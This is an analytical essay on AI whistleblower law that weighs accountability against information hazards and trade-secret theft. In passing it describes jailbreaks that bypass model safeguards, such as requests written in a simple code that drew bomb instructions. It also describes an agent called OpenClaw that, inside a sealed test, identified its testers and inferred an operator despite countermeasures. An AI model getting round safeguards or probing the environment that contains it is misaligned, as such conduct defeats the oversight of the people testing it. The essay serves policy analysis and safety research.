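# Whether broad protection for AI safety disclosures conflicts with security and information hazards

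## What do AI employees want to disclose, and what does the law protect now?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing. In the United States, most of these laws protect a worker only when the report concerns a breach of law. That condition is a poor fit for companies that build advanced AI systems, because few rules yet govern what they may build or release, and their staff are often the first to learn that a system is dangerous. A safety disclosure is a worker's report that an AI company's system or practice endangers people, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Since 2024, employees, legislators and lawyers have argued over whether the law should protect these disclosures more widely. Opponents of wider protection object that such reports could spread hazardous technical detail or expose valuable secrets. Supporters answer that secrecy mostly spares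 companies from having to account for what they do.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example that is central to this question. A company's internal safety tests show that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get round a model's safeguards), its new model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and no law forbids the release. One of the testers wants to tell the government. Separate bodies of law govern whether the company may fire her for that, sue her, or hold her to a promise of silence, and the fact that the company has done nothing illegal weakens her position under all of them.

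Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, so the tester would look first to the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and from adopting policies that prevent such reports. According to the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), these protections apply only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or noncompliance with a rule or regulation. The tester would not meet this condition, because the information discloses only a danger.

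The condition is somewhat flexible. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which an employee misunderstood an equal pay law and reported a violation that hadn't occurred. The appeal court held that a reasonable belief was enough. A tester who reasonably thought the release was illegal could make the same argument, but not after learning from a lawyer that it was lawful. Being better informed about the law can therefore weaken an employee's claim.

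Subdivision (g) narrows the section further by excluding employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The statement alone that a model helps with bioweapons might not be a trade secret, but the prompts, transcripts and test methods that would let an official check it might well be.

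Contracts may also restrict what a tester can disclose. Technology companies commonly require a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information. Some have added a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it rests on public facts, as OpenAI did in the exit papers that caused a scandal in May 2024. California limits such contracts through the Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022. The law grew out of the #MeToo movement, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing* (2022), and its wording still reflects that origin. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 12964.5*, an employer may not use a non-disparagement clause to deny an employee the right to disclose "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", and a separation agreement may not prohibit such disclosures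 either. The definition covers harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. But the Act expressly lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, so it does not protect a tester who discloses test results on a lawfully released model.

Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But as LawAI points out, an NDA can still deter people, because nobody knows in advance how a court will rule.

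The last body of law is trade secret law. A company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret, and stealing one is a federal crime. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected some whistleblowers. GovInfo's *Economic espionage*, the official print of the federal trade secret chapter, provides that nobody is criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The rule also covers filing the secret under seal in a lawsuit. The tester could report in confidence to the right official and still fall outside the rule because she suspects no violation.

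She seems unlikely to be prosecuted. The ordinary theft provision requires that a person intend to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the act will injure the owner. A person who warns an official is not trying to enrich anybody. A civil suit is a more realistic threat. So is a suit for breach of the NDA, because the rule covers liability under trade secret law and its text does not mention contracts.

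Other laws fill part of the gap. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, though some protect particular trades. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help staff of publicly traded AI companies if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules. State courts often allow a claim for a dismissal that offends clear public policy, which can include public safety, but workers find out whether they are protected only after losing their jobs. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and federal employees have a similar right. American law therefore already protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, although California's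 general statute does not. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 for developers of the most powerful models, probably covers this tester if she is an employee whose job is to assess such risks. It does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, and AI companies often use them for safety testing.

### Job protection and immunity

"Protection" can mean either anti-retaliation protection or immunity, which cover different risks. Anti-retaliation protection bars an employer from dismissing or punishing a worker for a disclosure. If the company breaks this rule, the worker can complain to an agency or go to court, and may recover the job or the lost pay. Immunity bars anyone from suing or prosecuting a person for making a given disclosure, but it does not by itself stop the employer from dismissing that person.

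An engineer who passes a confidential file that proves a crime through a lawyer to a prosecutor is immune from a trade secret claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Act does not forbid the company to fire her, however. For that protection she needs California's section 1102.5, but subdivision (g) excludes trade secret breaches. The two statutes leave open whether a disclosure that federal law excuses still counts as a breach under the California section, so the company might be unable to sue her over the file but still able to dismiss her for sharing it.

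The opposite can happen too. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would entitle a worker punished for reporting a serious AI danger to reinstatement and double back pay. It contains no immunity from trade secret claims, and it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. Suppose the tester hands over secret transcripts to prove a danger that breaks no law. The company could sue over the transcripts and argue that handing them over was not a lawful act, which would remove the job protection as well. A court's ruling is hard to predict.

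A legislature can grant job protection without granting immunity. A rule that stops a company from firing an employee for giving a warning does not, by itself, permit the employee to hand over the company's files. Much of the alarm about whistleblower bills is about immunity, which the bills may not contain.

### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about practices that are dangerous but legal. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from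 raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

They also described information that only insiders have about what the systems can and cannot do, how adequate the safeguards are, and how likely various kinds of harm may be. They said companies at the time had weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

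The signatories asked companies for promises, whereas later campaigns asked for laws. They wanted companies to end agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted employees to be free to raise concerns in public "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". Only their last principle directly challenged secrecy, because it would protect employees who publish confidential information after other processes have failed.

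Other writers have since added to the list of things an employee might want to report. A company may ignore its own safety rules, which usually means breaking a promise but is often legal. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that the law should cover reports of this, and that such a law would have covered many of the concerns employees have raised. The danger may also be less dramatic than a bioweapon. Ben Gantt, a law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who learns that a model induces emotional attachment in users and contributes to psychotic episodes.

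Sometimes it is unclear whether the conduct an employee wants to report is legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applies, but before then an employee could not be sure whether a report would be protected. Bullock and Arnold compare this to the early years of file sharing. Napster started in 1999, and by the time the courts had settled its legal status, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Courts treated those as legal until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. If a whistleblower law had protected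 only reports of legal violations, its coverage would have changed with each ruling, several years behind the technology.

### Three senses of "broad"

People who call a whistleblower law broad, or too broad, may mean any of three things. A law is broad in subject if it protects warnings about a danger even if no law was broken. It is broad in recipient if it protects workers who tell the press or the public, not just those who report to the government or inside the company. It is broad in content if it protects disclosures that include secrets. The laws the tester would consult differ a good deal on these points.

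| Law | Subject | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Violations of law, on reasonable belief | Government agencies; supervisors and colleagues with authority to act | Excludes breaches of trade secret confidentiality |
| Silenced No More Act | Conduct the worker reasonably believes unlawful | No limit stated | Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information, at least where no unlawful act is involved |
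| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Suspected violations of law | Officials and attorneys, in confidence; sealed court filings | Includes trade secrets |

The Silenced No More Act lets an employee tell a newspaper about an unlawful act without breaching a contract. The federal immunity covers even a company's most valuable secret, provided the employee discloses it in confidence to an official or a lawyer. But each of the three protections covers only a narrow range of subjects, so none of them helps the tester. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a broader range, extending to substantial and specific dangers, but, as Bullock and Arnold observe, it would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups.

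LawAI, which favours new protections, warns that a law covering every employee disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the right person. Those secrets include model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model, and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. Such a law might also protect someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Both security harms require a law that is broad in the content it covers and that protects disclosure to people outside the company and the government. Breadth in subject doesn't by itself cause either harm. If the tester warns an official in confidence, a rival can benefit only if the official's security fails.

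Breadth in subject still carries some risk. A worker who reports a violation can point to the rule, but one who reports a danger has to persuade someone that it is real, and will often need technical evidence. A law that is broad in subject therefore creates some pressure to be broad in content too.

The accountability claim is that if the gravest AI risks mostly break no law, a statute that covers a narrow range of subjects protects few of the warnings that matter, and confidentiality agreements suppress the rest. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), one of the federal bill's sponsors, says that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs deter employees even from going to the federal government, including Congress. This is a sponsor's argument, and it doesn't measure how many people stayed silent. If it is correct, however, current secrecy goes well beyond what security requires, because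 a confidential report to a government body gives competitors nothing. Some critics of secrecy also want to protect disclosures to people other than officials, arguing that officials may have no power to act against a danger that breaks no law.

Protecting disclosures conflicts with security when a worker wants to make confidential technical material public, but it need not conflict in the case of the tester's confidential report. How often the conflict arises depends on how much technical material a warning must contain to be convincing.

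## Which parts of a safety disclosure could cause harm if published?

A warning about a dangerous AI system can be a single sentence or hundreds of pages of prompts and transcripts, and the risk of spreading hazardous knowledge differs greatly between the two. Much of the vocabulary for describing that difference comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogued types of information hazard but did not assess how common they are or how they weigh against the benefits of information. His types help sort the contents of a disclosure, but they cannot settle whether it should stay secret.

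Four of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter here. A data hazard comes from specific, usable detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can sometimes work them out and learning that something can be done encourages people to try it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to dangerous information, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning can shorten the search. A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom's examples are a firm's way of organising itself and a bad role model, but the term also fits the complete record of a tester getting dangerous help from an AI model, which a reader could imitate without understanding why each step works.

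Bostrom's catalogue also includes intellectual property hazards, where a rival gains from a firm's secrets, and embarrassment hazards. A company can therefore correctly call a warning an information hazard even when publishing it would put only the company at risk. The hazards that matter for public safety are those that could help someone hurt people.

### An internal memo in five parts

Suppose the tester whose company released a model that helps with biological weapons had written an internal memo before the release. The memo has five parts: the claim that the danger exists, the test scores, the test method, a way to bypass the safeguards, and a record of the company's decision to release the model.

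The claim is one sentence long and contains no laboratory instructions. Publishing it would still create an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker would learn which product to try.

The scores add little to that if the memo gives only an overall result. A breakdown by task is more sensitive, because it could show which stages of the work the model helps with most. A voter doesn't need the breakdown, only the overall score and something to compare it with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard requires developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those thresholds before running the test.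 In one invented example, a score below the human novices' 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a higher score calls for more testing. If the company in the memo had set such a threshold and released the model without the further testing, a voter could understand the problem by comparing the model's score with the threshold.

Some details of a test's method help readers decide whether to believe the score without helping an attacker: the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote the answers, the agreement between graders and whether the safeguards were switched on. The questions and the model's answers can be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues list the kinds of detail that could pose a security risk: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to complete critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. *Expanding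 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts may also reveal weaknesses in safeguards and scaffolding methods (ways of building software around a model so that it can do more). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from methods of eliciting more of them, which could be sensitive to share. That distinction is hard to maintain because a thorough test tries to bring out everything the model can do.

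Redaction solves much of this problem. The STREAM standard includes a sample test question with the pathogen, genes and laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the task required a long, multi-step procedure and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test, as well as how many words were redacted.

The method for bypassing the safeguards is the most hazardous part of the memo, because anyone could use it immediately on a product already on sale. LawAI's concern about disclosures that help criminals reproduce a capability applies most to this part. The method is also hard to redact. The Singapore Consensus describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in a simple code, a flaw discovered only after release. Naming the code would have revealed the whole method.

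The decision record contains dates, names, objections and reasons. Publishing it could embarrass the company but would not help an attacker unless it quotes technical findings. Under the STREAM standard, developers should include some of this material in their ordinary reports, namely how long they allowed for interpreting evaluation results before deployment and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

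What each reader needs in order to judge the company varies by part:

| Part of the memo | Manager | Regulator | Voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Scores | Results by task | Results by task | Overall result, a human comparison and the company's own threshold |
| Method | All of it | Enough to check or repeat the test | Who ran the test, how large it was and how they graded it |
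| Way round the safeguards | All of it, to repair the fault | A working example, held securely | That it exists and roughly how hard it was to find |
| Decision to release | All of it | All of it | All of it, apart from any technical findings it quotes |

Voters mostly need the parts of a disclosure that are least useful to an attacker. But if the company denies the claim, a voter has little reason to believe one employee who holds back the transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. A company can arrange this for its own reports, but an employee acting alone would have to find a body willing to receive the material and comment on it publicly.

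### What a disclosure adds to what is already public

The relevant harm is what a disclosure adds, here called its marginal hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposes that information is high-risk only if it provides a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available". Governments already publish a good deal of information about AI.

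The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In spring 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), models from the two companies could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software or suppliers they trust.

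AISI also reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for generating them against the best-defended systems. An employee who discloses only that a named model is good at hacking, or that its safeguards can fail, adds little hazard, because a government institute routinely publishes such claims.

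The memo's biological claim adds somewhat more. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that AI makes non-experts almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than if they used the internet alone. That finding is about AI models in general, whereas the memo would single out one product. AISI also works with developers to improve the safeguards it tests and can have specialists review a text before publication, while an employee may be able to do neither. AISI's practice of publishing such findings is good evidence that experts consider some capability claims safe to publish, though it doesn't show that all of them are.

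Publishing a working jailbreak adds more risk than saying that jailbreaks exist, which is already public. That added risk grows as safeguards improve, because each working jailbreak becomes harder to find. AISI found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The risk can later fall, because a jailbreak for an older closed model is less useful once a downloadable model can do the same work. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them.

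Information can be unpublished without being hazardous. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies a score of 32% for disclosing the risks of their models, and found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. A memo about safeguard evaluations at any other company would contain new information, but much of it might be useless to an attacker. Company policies can blur this distinction. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing evaluations while limiting information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive material. If the published report leaves something out, an outsider can't tell whether it was withheld because it was hazardous or because it was commercially sensitive. The paper recommends that the company set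 out its redaction criteria in advance.

Marginal hazard also depends on who reads the disclosure. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator. Critics argued that the delay was futile because attackers could build their own version, and two master's students replicated the model to prove the point. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that one should consider all potential attackers, including the less capable ones. Publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. In the memo, a ready-made jailbreak would help almost anybody, because using it takes so little skill. The bare claim would mainly help people who could find a jailbreak once they knew where to look.

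They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice suits legislators, since a law that protects one employee's publication protects every similar one. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to enable misuse than to prevent it.

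This supports caution about methods and jailbreaks more than about warnings. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits other than security, and noted that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories accountable, which is the main purpose of many safety disclosures. They also gave weight to whether someone can apply a fix centrally. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a warning, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Later work such as the STREAM standard sorts the contents of a single report into what to publish and what to give to a trusted party.

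### Can harmless parts still do harm?

Dividing the memo works only if the published parts stay harmless. There are good reasons to doubt that they will, including that readers can combine fragments. Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous knowledge to a puzzle in which a piece is less dangerous when many others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. An employee can't know which pieces other people already hold. The model's name, its scores by task and a remark that the jailbreak took an afternoon might each seem harmless, but together they would narrow an attacker's search.

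AI makes this kind of assembly easier. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get round safeguards by building or modifying biological AI tools. In October 2026 AISI reported that it had tested whether agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information.

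The OpenClaw experiment concerned clues about an organisation, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons. It is still a good reason to remove more detail from the scores and the method than first seems necessary. That reason hardly applies to the decision record, which contains few technical details that someone could piece together.

Insiders may also misjudge what is dangerous. The tester may know a great deal about language models but little about virology, and she probably doesn't know what attackers are missing. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. But one of their cases shows that caution can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which severely limited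 how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

Those researchers tried to act responsibly but probably overestimated the danger, and their secrecy made the mistake harder to find. Company managers can make the same mistake, and they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The risk of misjudgment is therefore a better reason to have an outside expert check the material than to leave the decision to the employer.

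The hardest objection to answer is that a claim can direct attackers even if it contains no technical detail. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons were useful and began its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a programme too.

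Redaction can't remove this risk, but the examples are limited evidence about AI in 2026. They involved adversaries who learned that a whole class of weapon was worth pursuing, whereas governments have already published the general warning that AI could help with biological work. The memo would add the name of a product. The employee could leave the name out when speaking publicly, but then voters couldn't hold the right company to account. Naming the product creates a security risk, and its size depends mostly on how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak independently.

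Suppressing information also draws attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A company that sued a former employee over a one-sentence warning could easily make the warning better known.

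### Conjecture's policy on hazardous information

Companies can also set internal rules on which information is too hazardous to share. Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers knowledge that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as code that trains networks faster. It also covers the fact that the company is interested in a technique others have already published, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

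Conjecture defends strict limits on who knows its secrets by calculating the risk of a leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. Conjecture's policy therefore classes projects as secret, private or public, and only named individuals may know about a secret one. Adding a name requires a discussion with the project leader and a chance for the other members to object, and the infohazard coordinator, a senior figure, has the final veto. Staff sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, and anyone who intentionally breaches it is dismissed immediately.

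The rules make no exception for whistleblowing, so an employee needs the same approval to share a secret with a regulator, or even a lawyer. The closest thing to an exception is a promise that nobody will lose their job for "raising a concern in good faith", unless the sharing was particularly egregious. That promise appears in a passage about mistakes and doesn't mention outside reports.

The policy expressly excludes "PR hazards, reputational hazards", so the memo's claim about biological weapons and its record of the release decision would ordinarily fall outside it. But inside a secret project, all related information is secret unless the people who know the secret agree in writing to release it. A tester on such a project would need written permission from her colleagues and managers to report a decision that some of them had made.

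By Conjecture's arithmetic, an exception for confidential reports would only slightly increase the risk of a leak. Adding one official who is as reliable as the 30 people who already know the secrets lowers the chance of keeping them from 74% to 73%, although more than one person at a regulator would usually read the report.

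## Could whistleblower protection help thieves or rivals obtain models and methods?

LawAI warns that companies could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, to anyone and for any reason, a new recruit could hand over a former employer's model weights or algorithmic secrets without legal risk. LawAI objects that this would be unfair to the developer that paid for the work and would harm innovation in the long run, because developers have less reason to invest in research if competitors will soon have the results.

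Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes company executives' similar fear that staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", and calls it justified. LawAI suggests that a legislature could address this concern by protecting only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. Neither the federal bill nor California's SB 53 comes close to protecting every disclosure.

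### What a rival would need the law to allow

Most whistleblower laws limit who may receive a protected report. The federal bill protects reports to government officials or people inside the company, but not to competitors. If a law is loosely drafted, an engineer who changed jobs might claim that her new boss was a "supervisor" entitled to hear her concerns about her former employer. A legislature can prevent this by specifying that internal reports must go to the company whose conduct the worker is reporting. If a law also protects statements to the public, however, competitors can read them too.

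It also matters whether the law grants immunity or only job protection. An engineer who has left for a competitor doesn't need her old job, so a rule against dismissing her does little for her. The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution restrains her, and only immunity reliably removes that threat. Job protection could still help her, because the federal bill also forbids retaliation against former employees, and a court might treat a lawsuit against a whistleblower as retaliation. But she would first have to show that the law protected her disclosure, and giving source code to a competitor is not reporting a danger to an official.

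Even if the engineer had immunity, her new employer would not. The existing federal immunity covers individuals who report suspected violations in confidence, not companies that knowingly acquire or use stolen secrets. For the scheme to work as LawAI describes, a legislature would have to protect the engineer whatever her purpose, allow disclosure to a competitor, and let the competitor use what it received.

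The last of these conditions no longer applies after publication. Once a secret is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, and companies that had no part in revealing it can use it freely. LawAI's argument about research incentives is therefore strongest against a law that grants immunity for publishing technical material.

This concern is much weaker against a law that protects confidential reports. AI companies already do research in California, which does not enforce noncompete agreements, so their staff can leave for competitors. As the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the state also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets courts elsewhere block a move because the employee could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets. An engineer in California may not use those secrets at her new job, but she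 still knows them. Companies have invested heavily under these rules, though that doesn't prove that any further loss of secrecy would be harmless. A sealed report to an official exposes much less than the ordinary movement of staff between competitors.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are far larger than algorithmic secrets. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts, fills one terabyte if the company stores each parameter in one byte, or two terabytes if it uses two bytes. Sending the weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours for the smaller file and 44 for the larger. An algorithmic secret described in 100 words would take up roughly 600 bytes, less than a billionth of the smaller file.

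A training insight, such as a better way to order the training data or a setting that stops large training runs from failing, can fit in a paragraph. Someone can memorise it and repeat it in conversation. A written warning could therefore leak an algorithmic secret, even by accident, but it could not leak the model's weights, which an employee would have to copy separately. Nobody needs the weights to understand a warning. An official who wants to check what a model can do needs access to it, which the company can provide without handing over the weights.

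Someone who steals a model's weights and has suitable hardware can run the model immediately and strip out its safeguards, but gets only one model, which will become outdated. An algorithmic secret is useful only to an organisation with the staff and computing power to train models, but it may improve every model that organisation trains afterwards.

Sometimes an employee can't explain a danger without revealing a company secret. Suppose a company discovers a cheaper training method that also makes a model's reasoning unreadable to the people who monitor it. An employee could describe the method fully to an official and tell the public only that the company has given up an important means of monitoring. The public version would be less convincing and would still alert rivals that there was something to look for. Protecting a public warning like this poses a real commercial risk, whereas protecting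 a claim about bioweapons that gives no details does not.

Early work on securing AI models concentrated on the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to attack them. Some relied on insiders, whom an attacker could bribe, coerce or plant on the staff. The report set out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. It advised companies to keep copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and set up programmes against insider threats.

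Companies have since built on this work. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to describe how well its models should be protected. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights, a defence that works because the files are so large. It also required two people to authorise access to the weights. However, its security standard at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

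None of these measures requires silencing staff. An employee doesn't need access to the model weights to warn a regulator, so a company can restrict that access as tightly as it likes without discouraging warnings. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because researchers have to know them, and a limit on outgoing data won't stop someone from sending a method that fits in a paragraph. Companies therefore rely more on contracts and trade secret law to protect their methods, and these can also deter whistleblowers.

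### The cases of Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages about the infrastructure on which the company trains its models, uploading them to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. As plain text, that many pages would take up only about six megabytes.

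Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one young Chinese company and began founding another while he was copying the files. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors alleged he had an intern use his Google ID card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was promoting his company in China.

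A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the trade secret counts, although he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

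On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets.

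The second case is a civil suit. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had worked on every part of its technology. xAI alleges that he uploaded confidential files to personal storage on 25 July, three days before resigning to join OpenAI (PPC Land, *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also claims that Li confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, but had changed the password to an account containing the files. At a hearing in September, his lawyer raised the right against self-incrimination because criminal charges were possible.

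Within days, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information had been deleted. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers. The order was temporary and did not finally decide whether he had stolen anything. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

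Ding planned a business with what he took, and xAI accuses Li of taking its code to a competitor. Neither case involved a warning about a danger. A safety regulator would have learned little from Ding's chip documents, and nobody needs a company's entire source code to explain one hazard. What a person took and where it went are more useful than secrecy for telling thieves from whistleblowers, because a whistleblower who fears dismissal may also copy files quietly.

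A thief might file a token safety report before leaving, hoping to gain whistleblower protection. If the law protects particular disclosures, his email to a regulator would be protected but his upload of the source code would not. The tactic would work if the law instead protected anyone who had once blown the whistle, whatever else they did.

The dispute over Li also suggests how legal tools meant to stop theft could harm whistleblowers. The order barred him from disclosing any of xAI's confidential information to third parties, with no exception for reports to government. The court had little reason to include an exception, because xAI had accused him of taking code to a competitor. The same wording in an order against a whistleblower could stop her from warning a regulator.

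Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly told his supervisors that it was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. His claims, like xAI's against Li, are allegations. But his complaint involves no missing files, and the disclosures he describes went to his managers and gave competitors no information.

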